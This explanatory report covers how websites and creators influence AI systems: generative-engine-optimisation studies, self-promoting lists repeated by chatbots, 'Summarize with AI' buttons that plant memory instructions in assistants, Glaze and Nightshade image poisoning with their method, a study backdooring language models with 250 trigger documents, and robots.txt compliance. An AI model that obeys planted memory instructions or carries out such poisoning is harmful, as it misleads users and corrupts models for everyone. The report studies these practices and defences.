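In its guide for site owners, Google describes how it produces AI Overviews (the generated answers above its search results) and AI Mode (a fuller AI version of search). A model first turns the user's question into several searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The system then retrieves pages from Google's ordinary index, reads the relevant parts and writes an answer with links. It can use only pages that Google could show in normal results.

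*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, expresses the chance that an AI search tool cites a page as the product of three probabilities: that the tool searches the web, that it then retrieves the page, and that it cites a page it has retrieved. Publishers can do little about whether the tool searches. They can make a page easier to retrieve by keeping it open to crawlers and relevant to the question, and its wording may affect how much of it the answer uses.

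In one study that Martinez cites, ChatGPT searched the web in only 42.2% of runs. If a page turns up in 10% of those searches and ChatGPT cites it half the time it turns up, the page appears in about 2.1% of all answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate from 50% to 70% but cuts retrieval from 10% to 7% leaves that share at about 2.1%.

### The paper that named GEO

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) skipped the retrieval stage by giving GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each test query and asking for an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways, such as adding statistics, adding quotations or simplifying the language. Their main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with later sentences counting for less.

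An unmodified page had a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and citing sources to 24.6%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The gain from quotations was 41% in relative terms, which is the source of the industry's often-repeated "up to 40%" figure.

Because the five pages divide a fixed total, a page can gain only if at least one other loses. When all five added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this as a way for small publishers to compete with large ones. They also tested Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool, and found gains of up to 37%. Martinez points out that they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity did not have to find the pages.

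The paper paid less attention to whether the additions were true. In one of its successful examples, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots at work. The example shows no source for the 70% figure. The addition raised the article's visibility by 65.5%.

### What later studies found

Rewriting pages to suit AI answers is also called *conversational SEO*. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that it was largely ineffective and that traditional SEO, which gets a page ranked higher before the model reads it, increased citations much more. According to Martinez, only three of the benchmark's 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, none of them in question answering. Gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the same method.

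Another benchmark, SAGEO Arena, restored the retrieval step to the test. Rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited. Martinez therefore rejects "GEO increases visibility by 40%" as a general claim, and found no technique that had a lasting effect across platforms on whether AI tools find a page. Relevance to the question and a high position among the retrieved pages help most reliably. Figures, dates and prices that a model can easily extract help somewhat.

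*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) found that AI search strongly favours third-party coverage over a brand's own pages. Martinez notes that the study was observational and had industry support. But if the finding is right, it gives companies a reason to get themselves mentioned elsewhere, honestly or not.

The most realistic test so far is also the hardest to reconcile with the hope that good writing wins. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each. All six gave the same specifications and nearly the same price, but five had been rewritten using different GEO methods. The researchers then asked AI tools to rank the six. One method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text according to how a model ranks it. The table shows how often three of the six versions came first.

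| System | Original | CORE | Added statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.5% | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| Grok | 0% | 67.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini | 10.0% | 66.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude (given the text directly, 78 brands) | 44.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Claude usually put CORE's version last. Any two of the three tools that read the live pages chose the same winner for a brand only 49% to 66% of the time. Link order also affected Gemini's rankings. At equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of them when the researchers shuffled the links for each brand, but under 30% with either of two fixed orders.

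The researchers gave the tools the pages' addresses, so they didn't test whether the tools would have found the pages on their own. The methods also rewrote both the seller's description and the seven customer reviews on each page. That is harmless for an invented brand, but a real company that rewrote its customers' reviews would be faking them. CORE's large lead therefore doesn't show how much a company could gain honestly.

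Kong's group used an automated checker to check the numbers in the product descriptions. It flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics, because the instructions for adding statistics allow hypothetical data. One description included an "18% improvement in heat retention" that the specifications didn't support. The checker flagged six of the 320 descriptions written with the other four methods.

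### Writing openly for machines

Clear headings and sourced facts are uncontroversial, since they help people as much as software. Files written only for AI systems are slightly more unusual. The best known is llms.txt, which the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024 as a plain-text file to guide language models to a site's most useful content. Google's *Latest documentation updates* says that such a file neither helps nor harms a site in Google Search, and that owners may keep one for other services. Search Engine Journal adds that a file Google ignores may still be useful to AI agents.

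An llms.txt file is public, so it deceives nobody as long as it matches the site. Giving AI crawlers separate versions of whole pages is more contentious. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Google and Bing both signalled in February 2026 that they regard this as cloaking. Google's written definition of cloaking is narrower, because it requires an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. A plain-text copy misleads no one if it is faithful to the human version, but might if it adds claims.

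The economist Tyler Cowen and the essayist Gwern Branwen have said publicly that they write partly for future AI systems, which may learn from their work in training. This is an attempt to influence a model, but people can also read the essays and argue with them. Publishing the same opinion thousands of times under invented names would be harder to defend, because a model trained on those pages would learn a false picture of how many people held it.

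Companies' own "best of" lists are also public. In these articles about the best products in its field, a company puts itself first and includes some competitors. According to PPC Land, Lily Ray, a search marketer at the agency Amsive, found in May 2025 that this was enough to get the company's claim to be the best into AI Overviews. She called the tactic "remarkably simple".

### The hot-dog test

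Ray passed the tip to Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, who tried it in early 2026. He describes the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. He published an article on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact.

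Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for Germain's subject, so his page had little competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, the AI tool she tried still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. Germain's test shows that a single page can supply the answer when there is no other information, but not that one page could do the same for "best mortgage lender".

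Germain did find serious cases, including a medical product whose AI-generated description relied on a fake study that its maker had published. He also cites an unnamed study in which ChatGPT used a company's self-promoting list about 44% of the time when asked for the best of something. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Germain's article made the false claim openly, with no hidden text or instructions to a model, which makes the method hard to catch with rules about concealment. Readers who see "I'm the best" on Germain's own website can allow for bias, but this is much harder when an AI tool repeats the claim as fact, especially if they never click the link.

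### Recommendation poisoning

Some companies use a more direct method, which Microsoft (2026) calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A web page offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the site in later conversations on the same subject.

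Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts were written to store an entire sales pitch. Free tools for making the buttons are advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

The count doesn't measure how many people clicked or how many assistants followed the instructions. Microsoft says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

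The button's instruction arrives as the user's own message, unlike the hidden prompts that some website owners put in their pages, so the assistant has good reason to follow it. The label mentions only a summary, though the visitor could read the full request by checking the link or looking at the chat window. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which is software that gets onto people's computers without their informed consent and keeps showing them ads.

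### What Google changed on 15 May 2026

In March 2025, Google's spam policies defined spam as content meant to deceive users or "manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition to techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its systems "into featuring content prominently". One of the new definition's two examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

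Google called this a clarification, and PPC Land agrees that it added no new rules. But the new wording is broader, because a page can appear prominently in an AI answer without ranking highly. The new wording also removes the excuse that the policies covered only the list of links.

Google's change did not add a category for self-serving lists, paid mentions or prompt injection, though the existing ban on hidden text would cover many hidden prompts. Several of the detailed rules still refer only to search rankings. The policies apply only to Google Search, so they may not cover a button that plants an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. Microsoft's Bing guidelines, by contrast, name prompt injection.

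The guide that Google published the same day adds that making separate pages for every variation of a search, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses, breaks the existing rule against mass-produced content. The guide also discusses "inauthentic mentions", meaning artificial efforts to get a brand talked about on blogs and forums. It doesn't prohibit seeking such mentions, and says only that doing so "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land places that passage in the spam policies, but it appears only in the guide.

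### Where marketers and the law draw the line

Search marketers have no licensing body, so they tend to take their norms from what Google will punish. On the day of the change, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) warned that common tips for getting a brand into AI answers might now break the policy. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) quotes the search consultant Glenn Gabe, who summarised the passage on inauthentic mentions as saying that they are "risky", which is stronger than what Google wrote. Ray asked whether the passage covered paid mentions and agreements between companies to mention each other. She compared the situation to Google's 2012 Penguin update, which made it dangerous to build artificial links that had previously helped sites rank.

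Google's staff had been informally discouraging the trade for months. PPC Land reports that John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, said in August 2025 that aggressive promotion of terms like GEO could be a sign of spam and scams.

Under consumer law, whether a claim deceives customers matters more than how it reaches them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices likely to mislead consumers, and a chatbot repeating a false claim doesn't make it lawful. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and forbids companies to present review sites they control as independent. The European Union and Britain also ban fake reviews.

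These laws would cover a company that rewrote its customers' reviews or published a fake medical study. The "Summarize with AI" buttons may also be open to legal challenge, since the label describes only half of what the button does. A "best of" list under the company's own name is harder to challenge. The company doesn't present the list as independent, and the law generally expects customers to discount a vague boast such as "we're the best". But if an AI tool repeats the boast without attributing it to the company, readers may take it for an independent verdict.

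Germain suggests that the AI companies might be responsible in that case. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, but an AI answer is arguably the company's own statement.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

Google's definition relies on the word "manipulate" without explaining it. *AgenticGEO* (2026), a paper proposing a GEO system, describes the whole field as "strategically manipulating source content", yet says its own system works by improving content quality. Read literally, Google's definition could cover much of what Google's own guide recommends, since anyone who follows the guide is trying to influence AI answers. Google's rules on hidden text and cloaking are clearer because they describe conduct an outsider can check.

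Martinez proposes four conditions for acceptable optimisation, which are more useful than Google's definition:

- A rewrite keeps the facts and qualifications true.
- Its statistics, reviews and references are real.
- The page informs readers and gives no hidden commands to a model.
- It discloses commercial interests and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

Germain's hot-dog article fails because the contest never happened. A "Summarize with AI" button that plants an instruction fails the third condition. A self-serving list could pass if the company has real grounds for the order and says plainly that it is ranking its own product.

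Another objection is that Google has a commercial interest in the matters it judges. It sells advertising, and its AI answers keep readers who might otherwise have visited publishers' sites. This is a reason to be wary when Google tells publishers that special optimisation is pointless, though the independent studies mostly agree with Google on that question.

The conflict of interest matters more when Google penalises a site. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into a different part of Google's spam policies, the rule against publishing outside content on a well-ranked site to exploit its reputation. Google no longer applies manual penalties under that rule to results shown in the European Economic Area. It also promises site owners there faster and better-explained answers to appeals, and some can take a dispute to mediation. Google's policy page does not offer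 mediation to sites accused of manipulating AI answers.

Selective use of true facts is the hardest practice to regulate. A hotel might praise its sea views and quiet rooms on its website, cite real guests and leave out the nightclub opening next door. The page would satisfy Google's rules and probably Martinez's conditions as well. Hotels have always advertised this way, but an AI tool may turn the page into a recommendation that sounds impartial.

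Something similar happened in corporate finance before chatbots. Investment funds use software that downloads companies' official filings and scores their tone by counting negative words. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a word list for this purpose, because general dictionaries treat ordinary accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, 2020) compared companies' filings before and after the list appeared. Companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads cut their use of the listed words more than other companies, but made no similar cut in words that only an older general dictionary counted as negative.

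That contrast is good evidence that the companies were writing for the software, since a general wish to sound cheerful should have affected both sets of words. Securities law punishes false statements and misleading omissions in filings, but it doesn't forbid milder synonyms. Every investor could see the new wording, and it could be accurate.

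## How do artists' poisoning tools work, and do they protect anyone?

Many artists do not want AI developers to use their work, and since 2023 some have altered their pictures so that a model trained on them learns something false. The two best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, are free and come from the same computer science group at the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an individual artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage general image models whose developers collected pictures without permission.

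### How Glaze spoils an imitation

Anyone can *fine-tune* an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion by training it a little further on one artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model then produces new pictures in the artist's style whenever a user types the artist's name.

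One part of the generator, the feature extractor, converts each picture into a list of numbers called features, which represent both what the picture shows and how the artist drew it. Glaze makes a small change to a picture that moves its features toward another style. It first picks a style well away from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a realist portrait painter. An AI model then repaints the picture in that style with the same subject. Finally, Glaze adjusts the original until its features are as close as possible to those of the repainted copy, while keeping the visible change under a limit:

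minimise D(F(x + δ), F(t)) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change Glaze adds, t is the repainted copy and F is the feature extractor. D measures the distance between two sets of features. The size of the change, |δ|, estimates how different the picture looks to a person, and p is the limit on |δ|.

Because the copy shows the same subject, most of the difference between the two sets of features comes from style. Glaze can therefore use the small changes it is allowed to make to disguise the style rather than the subject, such as a tree or a face. Fawkes, an older tool for photographs of faces, has no such step. When the researchers adapted it to art, artists judged it successful only 41% of the time.

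To test this *style cloaking*, the researchers obtained 26 to 34 private pictures from each of four professional artists. They used 80% of each set for fine-tuning and the captions of the rest as prompts for imitations. At least ten artists then compared each set of imitations with the real work. They rated the protection as successful 4.6% of the time when the training pictures were unaltered and 94.3% when Glaze had altered them. In another test, Glaze had altered only a quarter of the training pictures, and the figure was still 87.2%.

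The researchers recruited the raters through the professional networks of artists who were already worried about AI, and the raters counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze. That's reasonable, since a bad copy is less likely to take an artist's customers, but the result then depends partly on how well the researchers made the imitations.

Glaze also has drawbacks for artists. It took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, and its changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Of the 1,156 artists surveyed, over 92% were willing to post pictures altered at the normal strength, and nearly a third would accept plainly visible damage.

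### How Nightshade teaches a model that a dog is a cat

Glaze does little against a company that trains a general model on hundreds of millions of pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of training is vulnerable because the data includes relatively few pictures of each subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million pictures, only about 0.1% are associated with the word "dog", and over 92% of concepts are each associated with less than 0.04%. Someone who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" therefore has to outweigh only the pictures associated with that word.

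The crude way to poison a model is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It took up to 1,000 of these pictures to work reliably, and software that compares pictures with captions can easily catch them. False captions also reach blind visitors, whose screen readers read them aloud. The paper overlooks this when it says the captions shouldn't generally affect visitors because browsers show them only when a picture fails to load.

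Nightshade avoids these problems by starting with a real picture of a dog and an accurate caption. It uses the same formula as Glaze, but the target image t is now a generated photograph of a cat. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, but the model learns to associate the word "dog" with cat-like features. After training on enough of these pictures, it generates cats when people ask for dogs.

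In the main tests, the researchers further trained existing models on 100,000 ordinary pictures plus some poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned pictures, about 0.1% of the new data, Stable Diffusion XL got the targeted concept wrong 85% of the time. The poisoning also affected related concepts, so asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog" didn't avoid the problem.

| How close a concept is to the poisoned one | Average number of concepts | Wrong with 100 poisoned pictures | Wrong with 300 |
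|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no real damage, since unpoisoned models also made mistakes up to 8% of the time.

The researchers damaged a whole model by poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each. Its pictures of people and seashells also got worse, although the researchers hadn't targeted those words. But this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, at least a fifth of the new training data. Artists would struggle to supply that share of a large company's training data.

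Artists would also need far more pictures to poison a large model that a company trains from scratch. In small-scale tests of this, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2% of them. The researchers put the average for existing large models at 986,000 clean pictures per concept. If the same 2% applied at that size, poisoning one concept would take nearly 20,000 pictures, all pushing the model toward the same wrong answer. The paper suggests that copyright owners could coordinate. For example, Disney might poison its own pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on what to do about "mermaid".

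These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of that time. They don't show what either tool does to the image generators that companies released in 2026. The researchers also poisoned the models themselves, so the experiments aren't evidence that pictures posted online have damaged a commercial model.

### What 250 documents can do to a language model

A later study of text models suggests that poisoning is much easier than it had seemed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added documents to the training data in which a rare code phrase came before a run of random words. After training on 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase,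 even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The models still behaved normally when the phrase was absent, so this result doesn't show that 250 documents can ruin a language model. Ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so clean data did not counteract what the poisoned documents taught the models about it. Nightshade attacks common words such as "dog", which also appear in many clean examples, so the amount of poison it needed grew with the amount of clean data.

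The result is worrying for a company that fears sabotage, because a saboteur knows the code phrase and can use it later. It offers little to a writer who wants to keep a novel out of training, because the model can still learn from the novel and few users will type the phrase. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a writer would have to hope that a developer collected them and didn't filter them out.

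### Removing the protection

Glaze's first serious public challenge came in 2023 from IMPRESS, a method for removing the protection from pictures. Its developers shared their code with the Chicago group, which replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that the method worked poorly on living artists' work and had been evaluated with automatic scores instead of human judges.

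Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. For each artist, they fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected work. People recruited online then saw one imitation from each model and chose the better one. They should have picked the imitation from protected pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

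When imitations were made with a standard fine-tuning script and no attempt to defeat Glaze, viewers preferred the one trained on Glaze-protected pictures to the one trained on unprotected pictures 30% of the time. Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. The two evaluations used slightly different training settings, and an artist can't control which settings a forger uses. Cleaning the pictures first, by adding random noise and running ordinary upscaling software, raised the figure to 40% for the typical artist. A forger who tried four methods and kept the best result did about as well as one with unprotected pictures.

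The judges weren't artists. Most artists Hönig's group approached didn't want to help with a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. An artist might notice flaws that these judges missed, but, as Hönig and colleagues argue, buyers of digital art often aren't artists either.

The Chicago group replied on the Glaze website that the cleaning also removes detail from the art, especially in faces and textured work. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable. After receiving the attackers' code, the group acknowledged that the code produced better pictures than the group's own reconstruction of the method. The group released Glaze 2.1 with changes meant to resist the attack. *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results in removing that version's protection as well.

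*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) also works on Nightshade. The researchers used the freely available tools to make their own protected pictures, then trained a model to recognise what the tools had added. LightShed estimates the added pattern in a new picture and subtracts it. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones. In the Nightshade paper, two of the filters that the makers tried had found only 47% of the poisoned pictures while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones.

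Glaze's developers kept its code private to make attacks harder, but LightShed needs only the program's output, which attackers can produce because they can download Glaze as easily as artists can. In November 2026, Glaze's front page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2 and promoted its support for newer graphics cards. The last change the page mentioned for countering an attack was in version 2.1.

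### Is weak protection better than none?

Hönig's group says the tools give artists a "false sense of security". An artist who trusts Glaze may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The makers answer that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and that artists understand they will have to update their tools. On Glaze's website, the makers warn that the tool "is not a permanent solution" and describe it as a stopgap until laws catch up.

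An updated virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, but an updated Glaze can't change pictures that somebody has already downloaded. A copier can keep the old files and wait for a better way to remove the protection. Hönig's group also points out that artists can't check how well the tool protects their own style, and the results varied a lot from artist to artist.

Whether an artist is worse off with Glaze probably depends on what they would do without it. Over 95% of the artists in the makers' survey posted work online. Of those, 53% had started posting less or expected to, and over half of that group thought this would significantly hurt their careers. For someone who has to post anyway, Glaze takes a few minutes, slightly reduces image quality, and may stop a careless copier. Someone who could keep their best work private has more reason to be cautious.

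Many artists have evidently tried the tools. Glaze had 740,000 downloads by June 2023, and Zhao later put the total at almost seven million, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. *Light in the darkness* (Research in Germany, 2025) gives over 8.8 million for the two together. Download counts don't measure how many artists use the tools, because one person may download several versions, while others use Glaze's web service without downloading anything. They also don't show how many altered pictures are online, which is the number that matters for Nightshade.

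### Music, voices, code and text

Researchers have built similar tools for other material. *AntiFake* (2023), by Yu, Zhai and Zhang, alters voice recordings so that software clones the voice badly. *HarmonyCloak* (2025), by Meerza, Sun and Liu, alters music so that music generators learn little from it. In *CoProtector* (2022), Sun, Du and colleagues propose poisoning code repositories to degrade programming models that train on them without permission. In *This free font "poisons" AI* (2026), Foley describes ShieldFont, a typeface meant to pollute unauthorised AI training.

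Hönig's group expects tools for audio and video to have the same weakness as Glaze, because creators must publish first and attackers can then take their time responding. Poisoned code is also riskier for other people than poisoned images, because a user can see that a picture shows a cat, but a programmer may not notice a subtle fault in code that a model suggests.

### The case for poisoning, and who pays for it

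The tools' makers begin their case with consent. Boing Boing (2024) quotes them as saying that model developers have ignored opt-out lists and that nobody can reliably identify those who do. Artists can't easily rely on copyright either, because it protects particular works but not a style. Many artists have found their pictures in training collections, as did a writer for The Markup (2023), who hadn't approved the use or been paid for it.

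A major concern in the makers' survey was that developers had taken work without permission or payment. One artist would have "no problem" with AI art if developers asked artists and paid them. This fits the stated purpose of Nightshade, whose makers, according to MediaNama (2024), want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying for a licence becomes a realistic alternative. They don't aim to break models.

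That argument works only if the poison is expensive to deal with. The Nightshade paper says that artists would benefit even if developers learned to detect poisoned pictures, because developers would then leave those pictures out of their training data, as the artists had asked. LightShed weakens this claim because it lets a developer clean a picture and keep it. The developer then has to pay only for running the cleaning software, which probably costs much less than licences.

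Harm to other people is a more serious objection to Nightshade than to Glaze. Glaze mainly affects someone who deliberately trains a model on one artist's work. The Nightshade paper says its attack changes a model's behaviour for all users, most of whom had no say in how the developer collected the training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" from attempts to spoil chatbots' training data.

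Poisoning can also affect other artists. When the researchers poisoned the term "fantasy art", the model also produced the wrong style for paintings "by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. Some artists might welcome that as protection, but others might object to a stranger changing what a model associates with their name.

A model that draws a cat when asked for a dog does little harm, and a developer who honours opt-outs can avoid most of that harm by not collecting pictures whose artists have opted out. This defence of poisoning is weaker if someone reposts a poisoned picture without the artist's opt-out notice, because a careful developer could then collect it by accident.

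Wilkowski (2026) is sceptical for another reason. In *AI poisoning*, he accepts that people can manipulate models this way but doubts that doing so amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content. Poisoning doesn't get anyone paid for pictures that developers have already used. It may still give artists some bargaining power, but only if developers find it a real nuisance.

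### How security conferences received the tools

Two leading computer security conferences have welcomed this research. USENIX Security published the Glaze paper in 2023 and gave it a Distinguished Paper Award, and it also won that year's Internet Defense Prize, according to Glaze's list of publications. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the Nightshade paper in 2024, although its title describes the method as a poisoning attack.

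The Nightshade paper's acceptance doesn't mean that reviewers approved of artists using the tool against real companies. The paper reports ethics approval for its user study, which covers the people who rated the pictures, not whether it was right to release the tool. The makers followed security researchers' custom by telling Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it, but they also gave the public a free program for exploiting the weakness.

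The researchers who broke the protections followed the same custom. Hönig's group told the makers of the affected tools before publishing, and the Chicago group thanked them for it. ICLR published the Hönig group's paper in 2025. That August, USENIX Security published LightShed, two years after giving Glaze its award. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creative workers needed to know they were "still at risk", and that she hoped to work with others on better tools.

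## What may a website do to crawlers that ignore its wishes?

Artists who post pictures on someone else's site can do little except alter the pictures. Website owners have more options because they control the servers that crawlers must contact. They can state a preference and hope crawlers respect it, or they can block crawlers or charge for access. Some owners go further and send crawlers into a maze of worthless pages, or give them text meant to damage any model that trains on it.

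Owners do this partly because crawlers cost them money. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, reported in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that AI crawlers make more than 50 billion requests a day to its network, just under 1% of all the web requests it sees. But the burden is uneven across sites. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues cite reports of sites that went offline under thousands of download requests.

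Publishers also fear losing readers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new way to license pages to AI agents, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, participants clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since people may see them more often for questions with short answers.

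### How robots.txt works

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. A crawler is supposed to read the robots.txt file before it visits anything else on the site. The file has a group of rules for each crawler the owner names, and usually one for all the others. Each group lists the paths that a crawler may or may not visit. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer path applies.

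AI companies now use different crawler names for different jobs. A newspaper can therefore exclude GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search.

Few young companies make that distinction. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt rules of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Of these sites, 467 named no AI crawler, 18 blocked at least one training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. Startups want people to find them, so publishers probably behave differently. By April 2024, according to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites in common training collections, up from almost nothing a year earlier.

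### Which crawlers comply?

Kim's team at Duke University ran a controlled test on one of the university's websites in early 2025. They changed its robots.txt file every two weeks, first asking crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to visit only one section, and finally to stay off the site. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two rules.

The table shows how often each crawler complied with each rule. For the delay, this is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, it is the share of requests for pages the crawler was still allowed to read. Under the total ban, crawlers were allowed to read only robots.txt.

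| Crawler | Operator promises to comply | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
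| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, and compliance averaged across types of bot did fall from 62% to 31% and then to 26%. But OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Amazon's crawlers obeyed the total ban completely. The bots that complied least were mostly programs that don't identify who runs them. Headless browsers, which load pages without displaying them and are popular with scrapers, had 1% compliance under the total ban.

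Some crawlers that appeared to disobey robots.txt may have been following the previous version, since fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread the file at least once a week. Other programs give a false name, which makes the real owner of that name look less compliant. The test also covered only one site, which some crawlers rarely visited.

In November 2026 Mehri and colleagues still cited the Duke test as their evidence on compliance, because their own survey recorded only what site owners ask crawlers to do. The test suggests that robots.txt works well on some large companies that have promised to obey it, and poorly on anonymous scrapers.

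### The standards meant to extend robots.txt

Since early 2025, an IETF working group called AI Preferences has been trying to give websites a standard way to say how AI systems may use their content. One of its drafts defines the uses, such as "AI training", and the other explains how to attach a preference to a page or site. The group had aimed to finish both by August 2026, but by July the second had expired after six months without an update, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences*. In August, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still stated that its text did not reflect the group's consensus.

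The main disagreement is about AI search tools, which can answer from a page without training on it. Notes from the group's March 2026 meeting, published by the IETF, show that the group had removed contested terms about search and AI output from the drafts. The members also confirmed that they weren't designing any means of enforcement.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by November the group had mostly agreed on definitions of training and search, but was still arguing about other uses of a page in AI answers.

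On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic meanwhile submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support it. A site owner adds a group to robots.txt but replaces the crawler's name with a standard label for a purpose, such as training. One entry covers every participating company, so owners don't have to keep up with a growing list of crawler names. Existing software can also read the entry because the format doesn't change.

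Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one has no official standing. Cooper thinks it may still become the standard in practice, because all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027. She criticises it for offering no equivalent choice about search, although Google and Microsoft control almost all of the search market.

*Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) points out that the companies also plan to apply the signal differently. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a voluntary effort that covers "foundational generative AI training" and leaves its existing crawler controls in place. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply the signal to grounding, in which Gemini looks up pages to support an answer.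 Rijo adds that sites relying on Microsoft's older opt-out, the NoArchive and NoCache tags, will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

### Blocking and charging

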